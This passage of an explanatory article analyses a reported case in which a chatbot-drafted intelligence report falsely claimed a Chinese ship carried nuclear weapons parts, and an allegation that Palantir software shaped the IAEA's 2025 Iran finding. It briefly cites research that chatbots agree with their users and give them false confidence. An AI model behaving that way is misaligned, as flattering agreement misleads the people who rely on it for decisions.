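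TechRadar points out that nobody has disclosed how the report was checked before it circulated, or whether the analyst knew about the error. Nor is it clear why officials looked at it again. Learning that AI had helped to write the report would have been a good reason to check it, but not evidence that the cargo was harmless, so somebody must also have compared the claim with better information, such as the manifest.

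### How likely a flagged ship is to carry weapons parts

Suppose that 1 ship in 10,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and that a tool flags 95% of those ships and 1 in 200 of the rest. Among a million ships, 100 carry such parts and the tool flags 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the other 999,900. A flagged ship has a 95 in 5,095 chance of carrying the parts, or about 2%. A navy that boarded every flagged ship would search about 53 ships without the parts for each ship that had them.

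The base rate for all ships may be too low for this one, because somebody already had a reason to ask about its cargo. If 1 in 100 ships that attract this kind of suspicion carries weapons parts, the same flag raises the probability to 66%. To estimate that rate, the officer needs to know how many earlier ships attracted similar suspicion and what inspectors found on them. The officer also has to make sure that the suspicion did not come from the same intelligence as the flag, to avoid counting that intelligence twice.

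Checking the manifest would have taken little effort. Suppose that a specialist who reads it recognises weapons parts 90% of the time and mistakes ordinary cargo for them 5% of the time. Her agreement with the tool would raise the 2% probability to about 25%, and her disagreement would lower it to about 0.2%. A specialist who sees only the finished report can't provide this check, because the report contains the tool's conclusion without the material she would need to judge it.

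Cargo ships are also slow, so a navy can often follow one for days, whereas NORAD's officers had minutes to judge a missile warning. Unless this ship was about to reach port, its pursuers probably had time to read the manifest before the aircraft took off.

### Claims without a probability

According to press accounts, the report stated as fact that the ship was carrying the components. Opening the containers is enough to check such a claim. If they hold water pumps, the claim was wrong, but a forecast of an 80% chance could still have been reasonable.

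Before anyone opens the containers, however, a categorical claim is harder to check than a probability because it gives a commander no number to question. A commander who sees 80% can ask what evidence raised the probability from 1 in 10,000. That increase takes a likelihood ratio of about 40,000, and an ambiguous line in a manifest is clearly too weak to justify it.

It also leaves each reader to guess how sure the analyst was. One officer may take "the ship is carrying components" to mean a 60% chance and another a 99% chance. If boarding makes sense only above 90%, they will disagree about whether to board without realising that they read the sentence differently.

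Categorical claims also make an analyst's past performance harder to use. If 70 of the analyst's last 100 claims were right, the next one has roughly a 70% chance of being right, but a commander cannot tell which claims are more likely to be right than others. If the analyst had given half of them a probability of 95% and the other half 45%, the commander could have acted on the first group and checked the second. A percentage from the chatbot would not have been enough on its own, because a language model's percentages need calibrating too.

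People who get fluent answers from software may also stop questioning them. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results and relied even on results they knew were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gives them false confidence. That would matter here if the analyst had asked whether the cargo could be nuclear rather than what it was, but the wording of the question is not public.

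### How the format hid the chatbot

The analyst's second use of AI, to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, may have been as important as the first. Ynetnews describes such reports as documents that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. On a screen, the finding would have been recognizable as a chatbot's answer, but officials who received the finished report treated it as regular intelligence.

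Trusting the format used to make some sense, because writing a formal report took time and gave the writer and his colleagues a chance to notice mistakes. Suppose 90% of well-checked findings once appeared in this format, but only 10% of unchecked ones did. The format was then evidence of checking, with a likelihood ratio of 9. If software can format any finding in a minute, 90% of unchecked findings may appear in it too. The ratio would then fall to 1, but readers who learned to trust the format when the ratio was 9 would have no way of seeing the change.

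An "AI-assisted" label would help only a little. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil service and entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. If most reports carry the label, readers can't tell from it whether AI corrected the spelling or identified the cargo. A useful label would identify each sentence that rests on a machine's judgement and the source a person has checked for it.

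### How common such errors are

One of CNN's sources said the chatbot's invention was not an isolated case in the intelligence agencies. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, adds that some veteran officials thought AI had put analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster. Several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools.

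This is plausible, but it doesn't give an error rate. If people entered 30 million prompts, a rate of one dangerous false report per million prompts would mean 30 such reports, while a rate of one per 30 million would mean one. CNN's story is consistent with either rate, and nobody has published the comparable rate for reports written without AI.

Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations that could supply some of the missing facts. They want inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the records of this incident and of an American strike in Minab, Iran. They also argued that no intelligence report sent to other officials should contain errors generated by AI. No agency could guarantee this, just as none could guarantee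 reports free of human error, but an agency could record how each report was made and count how often the reports turn out to be wrong.

The Minab strike shows why the record should include the age of the data. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, reports that nearly 200 children and adults died at a school. It cites earlier CNN reporting that commanders had ignored a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date. If that is right, the most useful check would have been to look at the date of the information, whatever software had processed it.

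### The MOSAIC allegation

On 12 June 2025, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The former British diplomat Alastair Crooke, the journalist Kit Klarenberg and others have claimed that the finding behind the declaration came from an algorithm in an IAEA system called MOSAIC, and that Palantir, an American data-analysis company, made the algorithm.

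The claim has some basis. The IAEA describes MOSAIC, short for Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology, as a project to replace the ageing software its inspectors and analysts used. The project finished in 2018 and produced more than 20 applications, for tasks such as handling governments' declarations, planning inspections and analysing information. Bloomberg reported the same year that the agency was using Palantir software to find connections in its data and help plan inspections.

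But MOSAIC is a collection of programs, and much of it is for keeping records. A program that links a company, a shipment and a building may suggest where inspectors should look, but making that link does not estimate the chance that a country is building a bomb. The IAEA does not specify in its description how much weight analysts give to the program's suggestions.

### What the IAEA found in Iran

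The IAEA's report of 31 May 2025 on Iran's past activities dealt mainly with old work at undeclared sites. The agency concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had used undeclared nuclear material in some of it. It also said it had no credible indications that such a programme was still under way.

Some of the evidence came from physical samples, which inspectors took at Turquzabad in 2019 and at two other places in 2020. Laboratories found particles of processed uranium in the samples. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had named Turquzabad in a speech at the United Nations in 2018, so inspectors had not needed an algorithm to suggest it.

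Even if software had chosen the sites, it could not have put uranium there. Suppose it had chosen three sites with no processed uranium, and that a laboratory wrongly reports finding some at one such site in 1,000. If the errors were independent, the chance of false results at all three would be one in a billion. Contamination in a shared laboratory could make that chance much higher, but that would be a fault in the laboratory, not in Palantir's software.

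The samples don't show what the uranium was for, and the allegation is harder to dismiss on that question. To interpret the samples, the agency also relied on documents, satellite images and information from governments. Iran has called some of the documents forgeries. Analysts may well have used Palantir's software to organise this material, and the software could have influenced them by ranking a forged document highly, although a forged document could also have influenced them without it.

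A separate IAEA report issued on the same day put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 408.6 kilograms. That level is close to weapons grade, so this was probably the more alarming figure. The material came from plants that Iran had declared and inspectors were visiting, so discovering it did not require a predictive algorithm.

The IAEA Board's resolution, passed by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets the agency inspect Iran's nuclear material. The resolution did not contain a forecast. A few days after the attack, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that it had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to build a nuclear weapon.

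| Part of the allegation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA has used Palantir software | Reported | Bloomberg's account of 2018 |
| The software chose the sites or judged the evidence | Asserted | It may have helped, but Israel had publicly named Turquzabad and laboratories found the uranium |
| An algorithm produced the Board's finding | Asserted | The published finding concerns Iran's failure to cooperate, and governments voted on it |
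| The finding preceded Israel's attack | Documented | The vote was on 12 June and the attack began on 13 June |
| The finding caused the attack | Asserted | Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 |

The resolution may still have made the attack easier to justify, or affected its timing. That would be a political effect of the vote, and it would have been the same whether or not analysts had used Palantir's software.

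Supporters of the allegation can point to Palantir's work for Israel's defence ministry, which the company has announced. That work is a good reason to want an outside audit of Palantir's software at the IAEA, but it is very weak evidence that the software produced the finding, because Palantir would have the same Israeli contracts either way.

### The records that would settle both cases

A useful test is to ask what evidence would remain without the software. The IAEA would still have the uranium particles, the measured stockpile and Iran's answers to inspectors. Press accounts suggest there would be no evidence in the case of the Chinese ship, because the chatbot's reading of the cargo was the reason for the operation.

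Outsiders can apply this test only roughly because they lack the records of what the software received and produced. The table lists the most important of these records.

| Record | For the Chinese ship | For the IAEA's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The manifest, intercepts and public sources, with their dates | The samples, images and documents behind each conclusion, and who supplied them |
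| Questions and outputs | The analyst's prompts and every reply | The searches analysts made and any links, rankings or alerts they received |
| Version | The name, version and settings of both AI tools | The software version and the rules it applied at the time |
| Human decisions | The drafts, the approvals and the notes from the late check | The analysts' notes on which outputs they accepted or rejected |
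| Past performance | Earlier cargo identifications, right and wrong | Every site the software flagged, including those where inspectors found nothing |

An investigator who had the inputs and the exact version of the chatbot could rerun the task 100 times. If the chatbot misidentified the cargo 95 times, the fault would be in the material or the model's knowledge. If it did so only twice, the original error would have been mostly bad luck, and asking again would probably have exposed it. A newer version might answer correctly every time, but that would reveal nothing about the version the analyst used.

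FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that, according to the National Archives, American agencies should keep records of their AI use and its results if they rely on them for decisions or official business. It is not publicly known whether anyone kept a record of the analyst's session.

Publishing the full records is unrealistic in both cases, because the chatbot's log would contain secret intercepts and the IAEA promises confidentiality to the governments it inspects. But an inspector general could read the log, and an auditor with access to the IAEA's files could check whether each conclusion in the May 2025 report would still hold without Palantir's software.
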